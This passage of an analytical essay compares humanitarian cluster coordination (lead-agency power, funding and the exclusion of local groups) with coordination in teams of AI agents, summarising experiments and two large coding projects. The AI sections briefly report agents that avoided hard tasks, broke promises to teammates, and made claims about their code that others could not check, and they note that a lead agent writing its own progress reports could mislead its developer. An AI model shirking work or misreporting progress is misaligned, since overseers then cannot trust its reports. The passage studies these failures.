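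Chaiban and Waaijman wanted to expand coordination by area but keep the national clusters, with clear rules on who decides what and how local problems reach the country team. They also warned that running cluster, refugee and area systems side by side could leave people unsure of their roles. If the area coordinator wants a school's last free room for a clinic and the education cluster wants it for lessons, the rules should already specify who decides.

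## Whom does a lead agency's power exclude?

A lead agency is supposed to look after a whole sector, but it also runs its own programmes, competes for donors' money and pays some of the organizations it coordinates. Cluster members that depend on the lead agency are less likely to challenge it. Local organizations and governments have had the least say in the clusters, and some organizations have limited their involvement to protect their neutrality.

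### When the coordinator also handles money

Suppose a fund has $1 million for wells, and UNICEF and two charities each ask for $500,000. UNICEF leads the water cluster, which advises the fund on which proposals to accept. One of the charities also drills wells under contract to UNICEF. UNICEF's coordinator has a reason to favour UNICEF's proposal, and the charity under contract has a reason not to object. Even if the choice is fair, the other charity may suspect bias and stop telling the cluster about its plans.

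Members of the logistics cluster had this sort of complaint about the 2007 global appeal. WFP, the lead, received up to 117% of what it needed, while only one of the eight other agencies that applied got anything, according to Stoddard and colleagues. In the protection cluster, 15 agencies applied and six received money, most of which went to OCHA and UNHCR. The water and nutrition clusters shared their funds more equally. Members had given their time to clusters whose leads then received most of the money, but the figures don't show that any lead abused its position, because donors decided who got the money and leads had extra duties to pay for.

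NGOs were also coming to depend more on UN agencies. As aid to the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda grew between 2004 and 2006, the share that donors paid directly to NGOs fell by 37% and 26% respectively. Stoddard and colleagues attributed this to pooled funds that went mainly to UN agencies, and to the money agencies were raising to build up their capacity and meet their cluster commitments, rather than to the cluster approach as such. But the second cause does come from appointing leads. NGOs funded through UN agencies received little for overheads, and some waited six months or more for emergency funds.

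In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, clusters at first helped decide who got money from the country's pooled fund. This let members carry out their joint plans, but Steets and colleagues found that it also damaged relations among them, led to "horse-trading" and lowered the quality of some funded projects. One respondent to their survey described cluster meetings at which organizations voted publicly on each other's proposals, immediately approving those from large, well-known organizations and eliminating those from local ones.

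The Congolese fund later restricted clusters to setting priorities and criteria. Steets and colleagues recommended similar limits everywhere, with small steering groups from several kinds of organization making the funding decisions. This seems sensible, because a cluster can say which district most needs wells without choosing who drills them. A lead could still push for criteria that suit its own projects, but other members can see the criteria and object.

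Giving clusters no role in funding would also have a drawback. Stoddard and colleagues found that members set priorities best when they had a compelling reason to, such as a common fund to divide. UNICEF helped manage two rapid-response schemes in the Democratic Republic of the Congo as well as five clusters, which made it easier to coordinate quick responses.

Coordination is harder to separate from the lead's own grants, especially in clusters made up mainly of its contractors. Such clusters are probably difficult to avoid in food aid, since WFP supplies so much of the food. But their meetings can easily turn to the contracts, which gives an organization without one little reason to attend. Aid workers also told Steets and colleagues that clusters often served to collect information for lead agencies whose own staff couldn't reach the field for security reasons.

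A charity that co-leads a cluster could balance the lead agency's interests. But some charities feared that the UN partner would dominate, and others couldn't pay for a coordinator. Some lead agencies were also reluctant to share leadership, and the example people gave most often was WHO in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

### How local organizations were shut out

Stoddard and colleagues called their results on local organizations among the most disappointing in the 2007 evaluation. In the countries they visited, local groups took part in coordination about as much as before the clusters, and gained no significant new funding or partnerships. Clusters did not translate their meetings and minutes into local languages after earthquakes in Pakistan and Indonesia and floods in Mozambique. Local NGOs tended to hear about meetings by word of mouth after sudden disasters.

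Three years later, Steets and colleagues found many of the same obstacles. Clusters often held meetings in English or French, used a lot of jargon and sent out information online. Many meetings took place in the national or provincial capital, which some local groups could not easily reach.

Meetings also take up a larger share of a small organization's time. Suppose a charity with five staff works on water, health and education, and each of the three clusters meets once a week. If each meeting takes half a day including travel, attending all three takes a day and a half of staff time a week, or 6% of the charity's working time. For an agency with 200 staff, the same meetings would take 0.15%. The charity could also expect little in return, because local groups received only marginal amounts from the joint appeals that occupied many clusters.

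Clusters lost useful knowledge this way. Local NGOs that did attend often had a fuller view of the crisis, and a Kashmiri NGO had warned about tents collapsing under snow in Pakistan. Aid recipients usually had even less say. In Chad, the health cluster decided to move a health centre from a camp to a village but did not tell the displaced people in the camp.

These barriers could be lowered. In Myanmar, local coordination hubs and an NGO liaison officer made coordination more welcoming. More local groups took part over time, and some formed partnerships with international organizations that strengthened the local groups' capacity. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, some local NGOs took part because they might get money from the pooled fund. Translators and liaison officers cost little compared with most relief work, so it is hard to excuse lead agencies that did without them.

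But larger meetings can be slower, especially badly run ones. Steets and colleagues recognized this but thought clusters should put inclusion first, even in a sudden disaster.

### Clusters set up beside governments

Clusters mostly failed to improve the position of local NGOs, which had little influence to begin with, but they could also reduce the influence that governments already had. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda and the occupied Palestinian territory, agencies barely consulted the authorities before introducing clusters, which then undermined local coordination. In Haiti, the water cluster held its meetings at the same time as the relevant national meetings.

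Pakistan's second experience with clusters was worse than its first. After the 2005 earthquake, the government organized its own relief commission to match the clusters. When floods struck in 2007, the government asked for a limited number of clusters, based on its own assessment of what people needed, but the UN-led country team opened 12.

Agencies built their own structures partly because some government bodies were weak. Agencies that believed they had to move fast also spent little time finding out what already existed. Agencies in general had little to gain from joining somebody else's system. The clusters' standard list of sectors was also part of the problem. It let agencies begin quickly in any country, but made it harder to adapt to the one they were in. The agencies had drawn up the list to fix weaknesses in international aid, so sectors such as protection and early recovery often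 matched no ministry.

If a government is bombing its own people, relief organizations have good reason not to let it run coordination. But that cannot explain a timetable clash in Haiti or the extra clusters in Pakistan. Including officials did not always help either. Many who co-chaired meetings with a cluster lead did so only formally, because they lacked staff or interest.

Some of the record is positive. In the 2010 survey, 46% of respondents thought clusters had made it easier to involve governments. The water cluster in the occupied Palestinian territory built on a forum that local civil society had set up, and it worked closely with Gaza's water authority.

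### Who holds the posts and the money

In 2024, UN bodies held about 50 times as many leadership posts in national clusters as local and national NGOs did, relative to each group's share of members. Governments held 12% of the posts, down three percentage points from 2023, according to Humanitarian Action.

Many local NGOs work outside the capital. Humanitarian Action's *Cluster coordination at subnational level* reports that they held only 7% of the leadership posts there, no larger a share than in national clusters, and that the UN's share rose from 56% to 61% in a year.

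| Share held by local groups | Who counts as local | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Seats on clusters' strategic advisory groups, 2024 | NGOs | 27% |
| Leadership posts in national clusters, 2024 | NGOs | 7% |
| Leadership posts in clusters below national level, 2024 | NGOs | 7% |
| Posts running the groups that link clusters, 2024 | All local and national actors | 8% |
| International humanitarian funding, 2024 | NGOs, Red Cross societies and governments | 9.5% |
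| Country pooled funds, 2025 | The same | 46% |

The figure for groups that link clusters was higher in 2022, at 11%, according to Humanitarian Action. The advisory groups are the most encouraging, because they help set a cluster's priorities. But unlike the cluster's lead, their members don't represent it to the Humanitarian Coordinator.

IASC (2024) reports that 37% of clusters had a local or national actor in a leadership role in 2022, which sounds much better. The two measures are compatible. For example, if three clusters have five leadership posts each and a local NGO holds one of the 15, then a third of the clusters have a local leader but local NGOs hold only 7% of the posts.

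Local groups' share of international humanitarian funding fell from 10.8% in 2023 to 9.5% in 2024, or about $3.6 billion, according to *The state of international humanitarian funding to local and national actors* (Pearson and Rieger, 2026). These figures combine data from UN agencies, the Red Cross and other sources, and count money that reached local groups directly or through other organizations. Donors and aid organizations had set a target of 25% in the Grand Bargain, a 2016 agreement on reforming aid, but no crisis with a UN response plan reached it between 2022 and 2024.

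The true share is probably somewhat higher, because international NGOs publish little about the funding they pass on. A group of them reported giving local organizations $717 million in 2024, but Pearson and Rieger could find only a small part of it in public databases. Counting all of it would raise the share to about 11%, still less than half the target.

Lead agencies share responsibility for this with donors, who choose whom to fund and many of whom prefer a few large organizations to hundreds of small ones. But UN agencies pass on so much of the money that their own rules matter too. Pearson and Rieger found that UN agencies gave larger grants on average to international NGOs than to local ones. In a smaller dataset on refugee-run organizations, grants also got shorter as they passed through intermediaries. Short grants make it hard for a charity to hire a coordinator, because it can't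 count on funding for the next year.

Pooled funds have done better. In 2024 they gave 35% of their money directly to local and national organizations, up from 31% the year before, according to Humanitarian Action's *Funding for Local and National Actors*. Those organizations were 48% of the recipients, so on average each received a little under 60% as much as other recipients. In 2025, some country funds gave local groups more than 70% of their money and others less than 5%. In nearly all of them, a few recipients got most of the money.

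### Why the Red Cross and Médecins Sans Frontières stayed outside

The International Committee of the Red Cross and Médecins Sans Frontières could have joined the clusters but chose to remain independent. Stoddard and colleagues attributed this to the organizations' mandates and principles. Both work in wars, where they may need permission from several armed groups to reach a hospital or a village. Commanders are more likely to give permission if they believe an organization follows the principles of neutrality (taking no side), independence (taking no orders from anyone with a side) and impartiality (helping people according to need).

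A lead agency with close links to UN peacekeepers can put that trust at risk. Some UN missions bring troops, political officials and aid coordination under one structure, and Humanitarian Coordinators sometimes serve as deputy heads of these missions. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Stoddard and colleagues listed the peacekeeping mission as a partner in running the protection and logistics clusters.

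The danger is greatest in protection work. Suppose a charity tells the protection cluster that a militia is holding women in a village, and an official at the meeting also works for the peacekeeping mission. If soldiers raid the village the next day, the militia may conclude that the charity informed on it and may close the road to every aid organization, including those that never attended the meeting.

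Steets and colleagues found that the UN human rights office's representative in a protection cluster could also head human rights in a peace mission. In Haiti, the International Committee of the Red Cross withdrew from the protection cluster because of its link to the peacekeeping mission. Similar worries kept other organizations from taking an active part in Chad, Somalia and Afghanistan. A related problem arose in early recovery where the lead, UNDP, had strong ties to a government involved in the conflict.

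Peacekeepers may be the only people able to stop an attack on civilians, which is a reason to share information with them, but an organization should be able to decide for itself what to tell them. UNHCR's confidentiality rules covered its own data, so a charity could not rely on them to control what other participants did with information shared at a meeting. Steets and colleagues wanted clear criteria for who could join a cluster in a given situation, and guarantees of confidentiality where the protection cluster had links to peacekeepers.

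Both organizations stayed outside the cluster but usually attended its meetings informally, so they still knew something of what its members were doing. This may be the best arrangement for them. They give up any formal influence over the cluster's plans but can leave whenever being associated with its members endangers their work. A small local charity that depends on the lead agency's money can't leave so easily.

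### What weaker organizations gained

Clusters also gave NGOs some new power over UN agencies, since peer review let them question the agencies' proposals. Several people told Stoddard and colleagues that UN agencies which had treated NGOs as subcontractors were becoming more willing to consult them. The improvement was modest, but before the clusters an NGO with a complaint about a UN programme might not have known where to take it.

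New and small organizations found clusters particularly useful. A charity that has just arrived in a country can go to one meeting and learn who works in its sector, which standards they use and whom to call. Without a cluster, it would need personal contacts to find this out, which favours organizations that have been there for years.

Clusters could also protect members that spoke out. A government can expel a single charity for publishing a report on abuses, but expelling a whole sector is harder. When the authorities in one district of northern Uganda threatened to expel Médecins Sans Frontières, the organization benefited from the clusters' collective support even though it stood apart from them. In Myanmar, the clusters allowed aid organizations to begin discussing protection with the government, a subject that would have been risky to raise alone.

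By 2010 Steets and colleagues met hardly any organization that opposed the approach in principle, and even the harshest critics in 2007 had not wanted to go back to the old system. This is good evidence that clusters were useful to the organizations that attended. It is weaker evidence about organizations that had never heard of the meetings or had stopped attending, because evaluators were less likely to reach them.

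### Local co-leadership since 2025

In May 2025 the reset's organizers asked local groups how to change the clusters. ReliefWeb's *Local and National Actors Speak Out* (2025) counted 1,046 participants, including 22 from governments. It reports that the participants' first demand was to require local leadership in coordination and relief work. They also wanted local groups to become the main recipients of pooled funds, and they wanted time limits on clusters.

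The proposal that Chaiban and Waaijman sent to the agency heads the next month partly addressed the exclusion of local groups. These groups would lead or coordinate clusters jointly with others from the start of a response "wherever feasible", and would get money for coordination and overheads. *Empowering Humanitarian Leadership* suggested adjusting the size of the international system to each country, from minimal support where local capacity is strong to a full set of clusters where it has collapsed.

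If the lead agency decides what counts as "wherever feasible," it can use the exception to avoid the commitment altogether, as with the provider of last resort. A lead agency that had to explain publicly why a local co-leader was not feasible would find it harder to refuse one out of habit.

Lead agencies and cluster coordinators heavily dominated the early work on simplifying the clusters, according to ICVA's *A strategic briefing for NGOs* (2025), although NGOs had several chances to comment. Civil society representatives from West and Central Africa complained that nobody had meaningfully consulted national NGOs and affected communities. One of the reset's ten areas of work, on putting people first, was meant to support locally led aid, but no one was assigned to lead it.

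Local groups received 46% of the money from pooled funds in 2025, well above their share the year before, and the Emergency Relief Coordinator hopes for 70%. The United States then gave the UN's pooled funds $2 billion. Usher (2026) reports in *Cash-strapped UN agencies receive lion’s share of humanitarian pooled funds* that the UN agencies' share rose sharply and direct funding to local NGOs fell sharply. The UN promised measures to raise the local share in the next round.

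Pearson and Rieger doubted in May 2026 that the funds could expand so fast and still favour local groups. Only 12 of the 18 countries chosen for the American money had funds that were paying local groups, and those funds paid them $245 million in total. Giving local groups 70% of $2 billion would mean paying them nearly six times as much. Large UN agencies can absorb a sudden increase more easily than small charities can, so a fund under pressure to spend quickly will tend to choose the agencies.

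The latest detailed counts of leadership posts cover 2024, so it is less clear what has happened to them since. After Tom Fletcher visited Ottawa in November 2026, Cooperation Canada's *Holding the Line* (2026) still listed more local leadership in coordination as a practical option for sharing power. The shift to local leadership was therefore unfinished, though some countries may have gone further than others.

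Local leaders will also have conflicts of interest. A national charity has programmes to fund and rivals to worry about, and it may have ties to one side in a war. Steets and colleagues warned that relying more on local coordinators could create such conflicts and put the coordinators in danger. A local co-leader that helps choose who drills the wells will face the same temptation as UNICEF, so the rule that separates setting priorities from awarding grants should apply to both.

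## Do groups of AI agents need assigned leads?

AI agents that share a goal usually do better when something divides the work among them, but this doesn't require a lead agent. In one large experiment, agents that chose their roles in turn did better than agents under a coordinator. Lead agents have been most useful for reassigning stalled work and taking charge of problems other agents avoided. The experiments tested language models, mostly on programming and office tasks, so any comparison with relief agencies is an inference.

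### How teams of agents fail

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as web search or a code editor, in a loop until it finishes a task. Developers often run several on one project. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) describes teams in which all the agents work towards one goal, but each has its own conversation with the model and can't see the others' reasoning. They share information only through messages and shared files. So, like the ten agencies choosing whether to send a truck, agents can have the same aim without knowing what the others are about to do.

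Groups of AI agents seem to fail in some of the same ways as groups of aid agencies. The AI company Anthropic built a research system in which a lead agent makes a plan and creates other agents to search at the same time. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs* quotes Anthropic's engineers, who wrote in June 2025 that without detailed task descriptions agents "duplicate work, leave gaps". Early versions sometimes created 50 agents, which distracted one another, according to extracts on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

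Cemri and colleagues (2025) read the logs of seven widely used systems for running teams of AI agents and sorted the failures into 14 types. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) gives one breakdown, in which about 42% of failures came from poor specifications, such as ambiguous roles, and 37% from agents that misunderstood or failed to inform one another. Most of the rest came from weak checking of results. Cemri and colleagues thought better models alone would not be enough, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly designed organization (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). Models have improved a great deal since then, so the percentages are probably out of date, but experiments in 2026 found many of the same kinds of failure.

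### Dividing the work in advance

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents 20 programming subtasks. In some runs the researchers assigned the subtasks beforehand, and in others the agents claimed them while exchanging messages. All the agents in a team were copies of the same model.

The teams with assigned subtasks typically finished 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. The teams that divided the work themselves were slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed. They also failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4. Agents wrote to the same file at once, overwrote teammates' finished work, and started subtasks before their prerequisites were ready.

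This is good evidence for assigning work but not for appointing a lead agent, because none of the agents was in charge. The researchers also knew all 20 subtasks and how they depended on one another, knowledge a relief agency lacks when it enters a new district.

Fixed assignments made the teams more vulnerable to slow members. The slowest agent typically lagged the average by 2.64 seconds with assigned subtasks and 1.42 seconds without, because agents free to choose could pick up work that a slow teammate had not started.

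There is also a limit to what any division of labour can achieve. If a fraction *p* of a job can be done in parallel and *s* agents share it, the greatest possible speed-up is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Five agents can finish a job up to 3.6 times as fast as one agent if 90% of the work can be done in parallel, but less than twice as fast if only half of it can. A lead can raise these limits only by making more of the work independent.

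### A shared record kept by a lead

In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026) later compared five ways of organizing a team of five agents. They ran 300 trials using two models. The teams analysed a dataset, repaired a faulty program or extended a software library.

The researchers had designed one of the five arrangements themselves, a shared record called a task graph. It lists each subtask, its prerequisites, the agent responsible and the progress made. Any agent can propose a subtask, and idle agents can claim subtasks that are ready. A lead agent keeps the record consistent, assigns work and can take a subtask away from an agent that has stalled.

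| Organization of the team | Accuracy | Tokens used (thousands) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared task graph kept by a lead | 80% | 148 | 3.5 |
| Equal agents, no lead | 74% | 419 | 3.7 |
| Lead who assigns work to four others | 70% | 379 | 5.9 |
| Assignments that a lead fixes at the start | 58% | 297 | 6.0 |
| Fixed job titles, such as architect and engineer | 34% | 397 | 11.5 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they determine most of the cost. The figures for tokens and time cover only successful trials.

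The task graph's clearest benefit was that agents interfered with one another less. With it, they overwrote a teammate's work about 4 times per trial, compared with 23 times under an ordinary lead and 35 times with no lead. Teams with the task graph were also more accurate than leaderless teams, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Teams under an ordinary lead were slightly less accurate than leaderless teams, so appointing a lead did not help much by itself.

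Fixed assignments did badly on the first two tasks. But on the library task, where the agents knew from the start which functions they had to write, fixed assignments were as accurate as the task graph. The clusters' standard list of sectors had much the same trade-off, since it let agencies start quickly but was hard to adapt.

The experiment did not include a task graph without a lead, so it can't separate the effect of the graph from that of the lead maintaining it. The lead did intervene, taking back a stalled subtask in 36% of trials. Mieczkowski and colleagues were testing their own design, which is another reason for someone else to repeat the comparison.

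### Choosing work in turn

The strongest evidence against coordinators comes from Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, whose experiment covered more than 20,000 task runs with teams of 4 to 256 agents. A direct comparison used eight agents and four arrangements, with another language model scoring the results on a scale from 0.25 to 1:

- Agents worked in a fixed order, and each saw what the earlier ones had finished before choosing its own role. They scored 0.724.
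- A coordinator gave every agent a role. They scored 0.640.
- Agents announced their intended roles, then made a final choice all at once. They scored 0.510.
- Agents chose all at once, knowing only which roles they had taken in earlier tasks. They scored 0.503.

Choosing in turn also beat the coordinator by 14% in a larger comparison with 16 agents and a stronger model. The fixed order worked like the agreed lists that let agencies break a tie without a lead. Agents could see which parts of the job were still missing, and they often skipped a task if they had nothing to add.

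Announcing their intentions helped the agents very little, apparently because they then changed their plans. Clusters have a similar problem with 3W tables that mix planned and completed deliveries. A report of finished work is more reliable, but the other agents have to wait for it, so a job with 16 agents takes 16 steps. Relief organizations could hardly wait for one another like this after an earthquake.

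Dochkina concluded that weaker models need fixed roles. In one test, the model GLM-5 scored 0.519 when its agents chose their own roles and 0.574 when their roles were fixed. But GLM-5 also scored higher when its agents chose in turn (0.800) than when they worked under a coordinator (0.713). Weaker models may therefore need more structure without needing a coordinator. All the tasks were invented and no people judged the answers, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to real work.

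Agents can sometimes settle a conflict without talking. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to divide up a set of goals, and conflicts arose when two or more wanted the same one. With five of the seven models tested, the agents separately reached the same decision in the first round in more than 90% of conflicts. Teams finished slightly sooner on average than under a rule that gave the goal to the lowest-numbered agent. The agents may have been noticing cues, such as who was closest, much as Regan expected people to do. But two of the models did worse than a simple program that used no language model, so this ability depends heavily on the model.

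### Does a lead need authority?

Cluster leads can't order members to redo their work. Agent teams often have a manager that can, and Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested whether this power helps. Teams of five agents wrote business reports about 43 laptops. For each laptop, one team had a manager that could demand up to two revisions, and another had a manager that could only comment. The roles, models and instructions for the workers were the same in both teams.

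The teams without the power to demand revisions wrote slightly better reports, scoring 4.72 out of 5 for usefulness compared with 4.62 for the teams that had it. The teams with that power also used 51.5% more tokens, and their reports contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". Their first drafts had been just as good as those of the teams without it, so the revisions seem to have made their reports slightly worse.

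Agachan and colleagues concluded that a manager's authority improves work the manager can verify and harms work on which it can only offer opinions. Their experiment gives stronger evidence of the harm than of the benefit, because both kinds of team were equally accurate on the laptops' specifications, the easiest part to check. The differences in quality were also small, and language models did the scoring. Every team had assigned roles, so the result is not evidence against assigning them.

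A manager without a clear method may also be of little use. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) tested a coordinator that could give its team any advice. The coordinator made no difference when the team needed no coordination, and made things worse when the team could not recover from mistakes.

The Humanitarian Coordinator in the Democratic Republic of the Congo could press the cluster leads largely because of OCHA's assessments. A reliable way to check the work is probably more useful to a coordinator than more power, whether it coordinates AI agents or humanitarian agencies.

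### When one agent is enough

A developer can often give a whole job to a single AI agent, which avoids some coordination problems. The humanitarian system doesn't have this option, because nobody can merge all the world's relief organizations into one.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and structure, giving teams and single agents similar amounts of computing. On financial analysis, teams with a lead did 81% better than a single agent, teams of equals did 75% better, and agents that worked separately and then combined their answers did 57% better. Most of the gain therefore came from dividing up the research, and the lead added only a little.

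On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Each step depended on the one before, and a lead that split the job into parts mostly created extra messages. For example, one agent looked up a recipe and another checked the inventory, although the agent doing the crafting could see both.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. As models improve, single agents will exceed that rate on more tasks, but developers will probably also attempt projects too large for one agent to finish in a reasonable time.

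The case for a lead as a safeguard against errors depends on how errors are measured. When they were measured by the extra work they caused, agents that worked separately multiplied errors 17-fold and teams with a lead only about 4-fold. But when Kim and colleagues counted failed tasks, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The smaller figures matter more to someone who only cares whether the task gets done.

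### Two very large projects

Two companies have described projects that used many more agents or ran much longer than these experiments. Neither company ran a controlled comparison, but both explained what went wrong as well as what worked.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, first gave its agents equal status and a shared file of tasks. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that each agent claimed a task and locked it so that no other could take it. Agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor replaced the locks with a better method, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and Lin wrote that "no agent took responsibility for hard problems".

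Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which completed them. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. Hundreds of workers could now write to the same project with few conflicts, and in about a week they produced over a million lines of code for a web browser. Fortune (2026) reported on the experiment in January.

Cursor also tried an agent for quality control and resolving conflicts, but it became a bottleneck, and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. The company changed the agents' instructions and models along the way, and Lin thought the instructions mattered most, so the planners don't account for all of the improvement.

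Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run, without a lead agent. An agent claimed a task by creating a small file, and if two tried to claim the same task, the software made the second choose again. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass.

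The agents got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which they treated as a single huge task. They all found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then changed the test so that an existing compiler handled most of the kernel and the new one handled a random selection of files. Each agent then found different bugs, and the team eventually compiled the whole kernel, at a total cost of just under $20,000.

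No agent led the team, but Carlini did part of a lead's job. He noticed that the division of work had failed and found a new one. He also gave some agents standing roles, such as merging duplicate code, work that agents focused on individual tests had little reason to do.

Both projects support what the clusters' record suggested about assignment and information. A list of tasks was enough when the work was already divided into separate pieces that agents would take. Someone still had to divide up the kernel, and Cursor needed planners before its agents made progress on the hard problems.

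### Which reasons for a lead become weaker?

When all the agents work for one developer, several of the reasons for having cluster leads become less important:

| Reason for a lead in relief work | Agents working for one developer |
|---|---|
| Organizations don't know one another's plans | Agents can share plans at once, but may not keep to them |
| Training specialists takes years | New instructions can change an agent's role in seconds |
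| Organizations compete for donors | Agents have no donors to compete for |
| Nobody can read every report | Agents can read faster, but still have limits |
| Several plans are equally good | Still a problem, and worse for copies of one model |
| Some needs fall between sectors | Still a problem |

Specialization probably changes the most. In Dochkina's experiments, eight agents used 5,006 different role names across many tasks. A team that lacks a specialist can often create one by giving an agent new instructions. However, some roles also need particular tools or permissions, and Cursor found that some models made better planners than others.

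In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two agents each added a feature to the same program and could message each other at any time to share plans. The messages reduced conflicting edits but did not make the agents more likely to succeed. Many messages were vague, late or wrong, and agents broke promises about what they would change. Such a team would benefit from a cluster-style lead that follows up on commitments, unless software could check the promises automatically.

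Large teams also produce more messages than any one agent should have to read. The task graph dealt with this by showing each worker only its own subtask and the others that subtask depended on, while the lead saw the whole graph. So limited attention is still a reason to have a lead.

Cursor's agents avoided the hard tasks, even though agents don't raise money from the public and so should have less reason than aid agencies to prefer visible projects. The cause is unclear, but difficult work can evidently go undone even without competition for donors.

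A developer also has more power over agents than a Humanitarian Coordinator has over aid agencies. The developer can stop an agent, replace it or block it from editing a file, and no governing board will object. This makes assignments easier to enforce, though an agent may still misunderstand one.

### Copies of one model

Many teams of AI agents are made up of copies of one model, which tend to reason in the same way. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested pairs of identical models in simple games. The pairs did well when both models had to choose the same option, because they usually picked the same obvious one, but they often still picked the same option when they had to choose different ones.

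Suppose ten agents each pick one of ten equally urgent bugs. If they pick at random and independently, they will cover about 6.5 bugs on average:

10 × (1 − 0.9^10) ≈ 6.5

When ten copies of an AI agent each pick one of ten bugs to fix, they may all reason their way to the same bug and leave the other nine uncovered. They cover all ten if agent 1 takes the first bug, agent 2 the second, and so on. Relief agencies rarely all choose the same task, because they differ from one another much more than copies do.

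Giving copies of a model different role names may not be enough to make them divide the work. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents scored only if they chose different targets. Neither publicly assigning roles nor making the model's answers more random reliably got them to do so. Asking each agent to predict its teammate's choice helped, but this failed when the agents had to choose the same target. A role such as "analyst" doesn't settle which of two targets to take, so an assignment has to name the task.

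This problem is a strong reason to assign work, but it only weakly supports appointing a lead, because a numbered list or a random draw outside the model can break the tie with almost no effort.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Having several copies check an answer therefore gives less protection than having the same number of independent checkers. A lead that is a copy of its workers may miss the same gap they did.

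### Agents that work for different people

Agents resemble relief agencies more when they work for different people. Each agent then has its own instructions and answers to its own user, and no single user can direct them all.

AI agents already often work on the same software project at the same time. In June 2026, they were opening more than 17 million pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) a month, according to figures from the code-hosting site GitHub in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in one dataset of about 33,600 such proposals, 79% were open at the same time as another agent's proposal to the same project. In a separate test that tried to combine 716 pairs of overlapping proposals, the edits clashed in 20% of pairs from the same agent product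 and 42% of pairs from different products. But the products were often working on different projects, and a comparison within the same projects was too small to show that mixing products caused the higher rate.

The agents in CooperBench had compatible aims, since the researchers had checked that both features could work together. But pairs using the leading models succeeded only about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

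The requests cannot always be combined. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) examines agents whose users may not know about one another, and describes collecting all their requests in one place as impractical at scale. In one of its examples, two features are meant for the same position in a command. The agents can satisfy both users by putting the features in separate places, but they first have to discover the conflict.

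A lead would need the users' consent, just as a cluster lead needs its members' cooperation. It could also have a conflict of interest. An agent that decides whose change goes in first may favour its own user, just as UNICEF's coordinator might favour UNICEF's wells. A neutral party, such as the project's maintainer, is a better choice.

Maintainers can keep contributors out, which cluster leads in Haiti could not do. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* notes that the maintainers of Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, automatically reject proposals from anyone they have not vouched for. This saves them time but favours people they already know, so it can exclude capable newcomers, as clusters often excluded local groups.

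### Who takes over when the lead fails?

The aid system returns an unmet need to the lead but has no rule for who takes over if the lead also fails. The task graph has a similar gap, since the lead can take work away from a stalled worker but no worker can take over from a stalled lead. Idle workers could still claim ready subtasks, so the team would not stop immediately.

A team should therefore name a deputy who takes over if the lead misses a deadline, for example by not updating the record for ten minutes. Claims on individual tasks should also expire, since Cursor's agents sometimes failed to release theirs. These rules take little effort to apply because software can measure the delay and make the change without a meeting.

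Running the deputy on a different model from the lead would be safer, because a confusing instruction that misleads one copy of a model will probably mislead another. For important work, the last deputy in line should be a person who has agreed to be available.

Dochkina removed the best-connected agent from teams of 32 and found that the quality of their work recovered by the next round. This is encouraging for teams whose members can change roles freely, but it may not apply if the missing agent was the only one with access to a database or to the team's reasons for choosing a plan.

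### Who may replace the lead?

A developer can replace a lead agent in seconds, which a Humanitarian Coordinator can't do, so the difficult part is noticing that the lead has failed. A lead that writes its own progress reports has the same advantage over its developer that agency heads had over most Humanitarian Coordinators. Agents in CooperBench also made claims about the state of their code that their partners couldn't verify.

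Whoever decides whether to replace a lead should look at completed work, not just the lead's summary, and should apply a standard agreed in advance, such as how many tasks may stall before the lead is replaced. Cursor's judge is a partial model. It was separate from the planners, and each new cycle began afresh, so a bad plan did not have to continue indefinitely.

If the agents work for several people, those people have to agree beforehand who can remove the lead. The IASC never settled that question in a way that let coordinators act against a powerful agency, and companies would find it just as hard to settle in the middle of a failure.

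### Who owns the work between roles?

Software can have a problem similar to that of a school without water. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) points out that one agent's part of a program may pass all its own tests and still break the connection with another part. A lead for each part would not prevent this, because each lead could truthfully report that its own part worked.

That paper proposes telling each agent how its changes affect the other parts. A checker then scores every change against the whole program, and the team accepts only changes that improve the program and do not interfere with one another. The closest equivalent in relief work would be for someone such as an area coordinator to check whether the school is open and usable, instead of asking the education and water clusters about their own projects.

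A shared test is probably a better starting point than an agent through which every change must pass, given the bottleneck at Cursor. But a test only detects a problem, and two agents can each leave it for the other to fix. The team also needs a rule for who fixes it. For instance, the rule could assign the problem to the agent whose change broke the test, or to a named agent if the cause is unclear. Testing is harder for work such as a business report, where nobody can specify exactly in advance what a good result looks like.

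### Would a shared record be enough?

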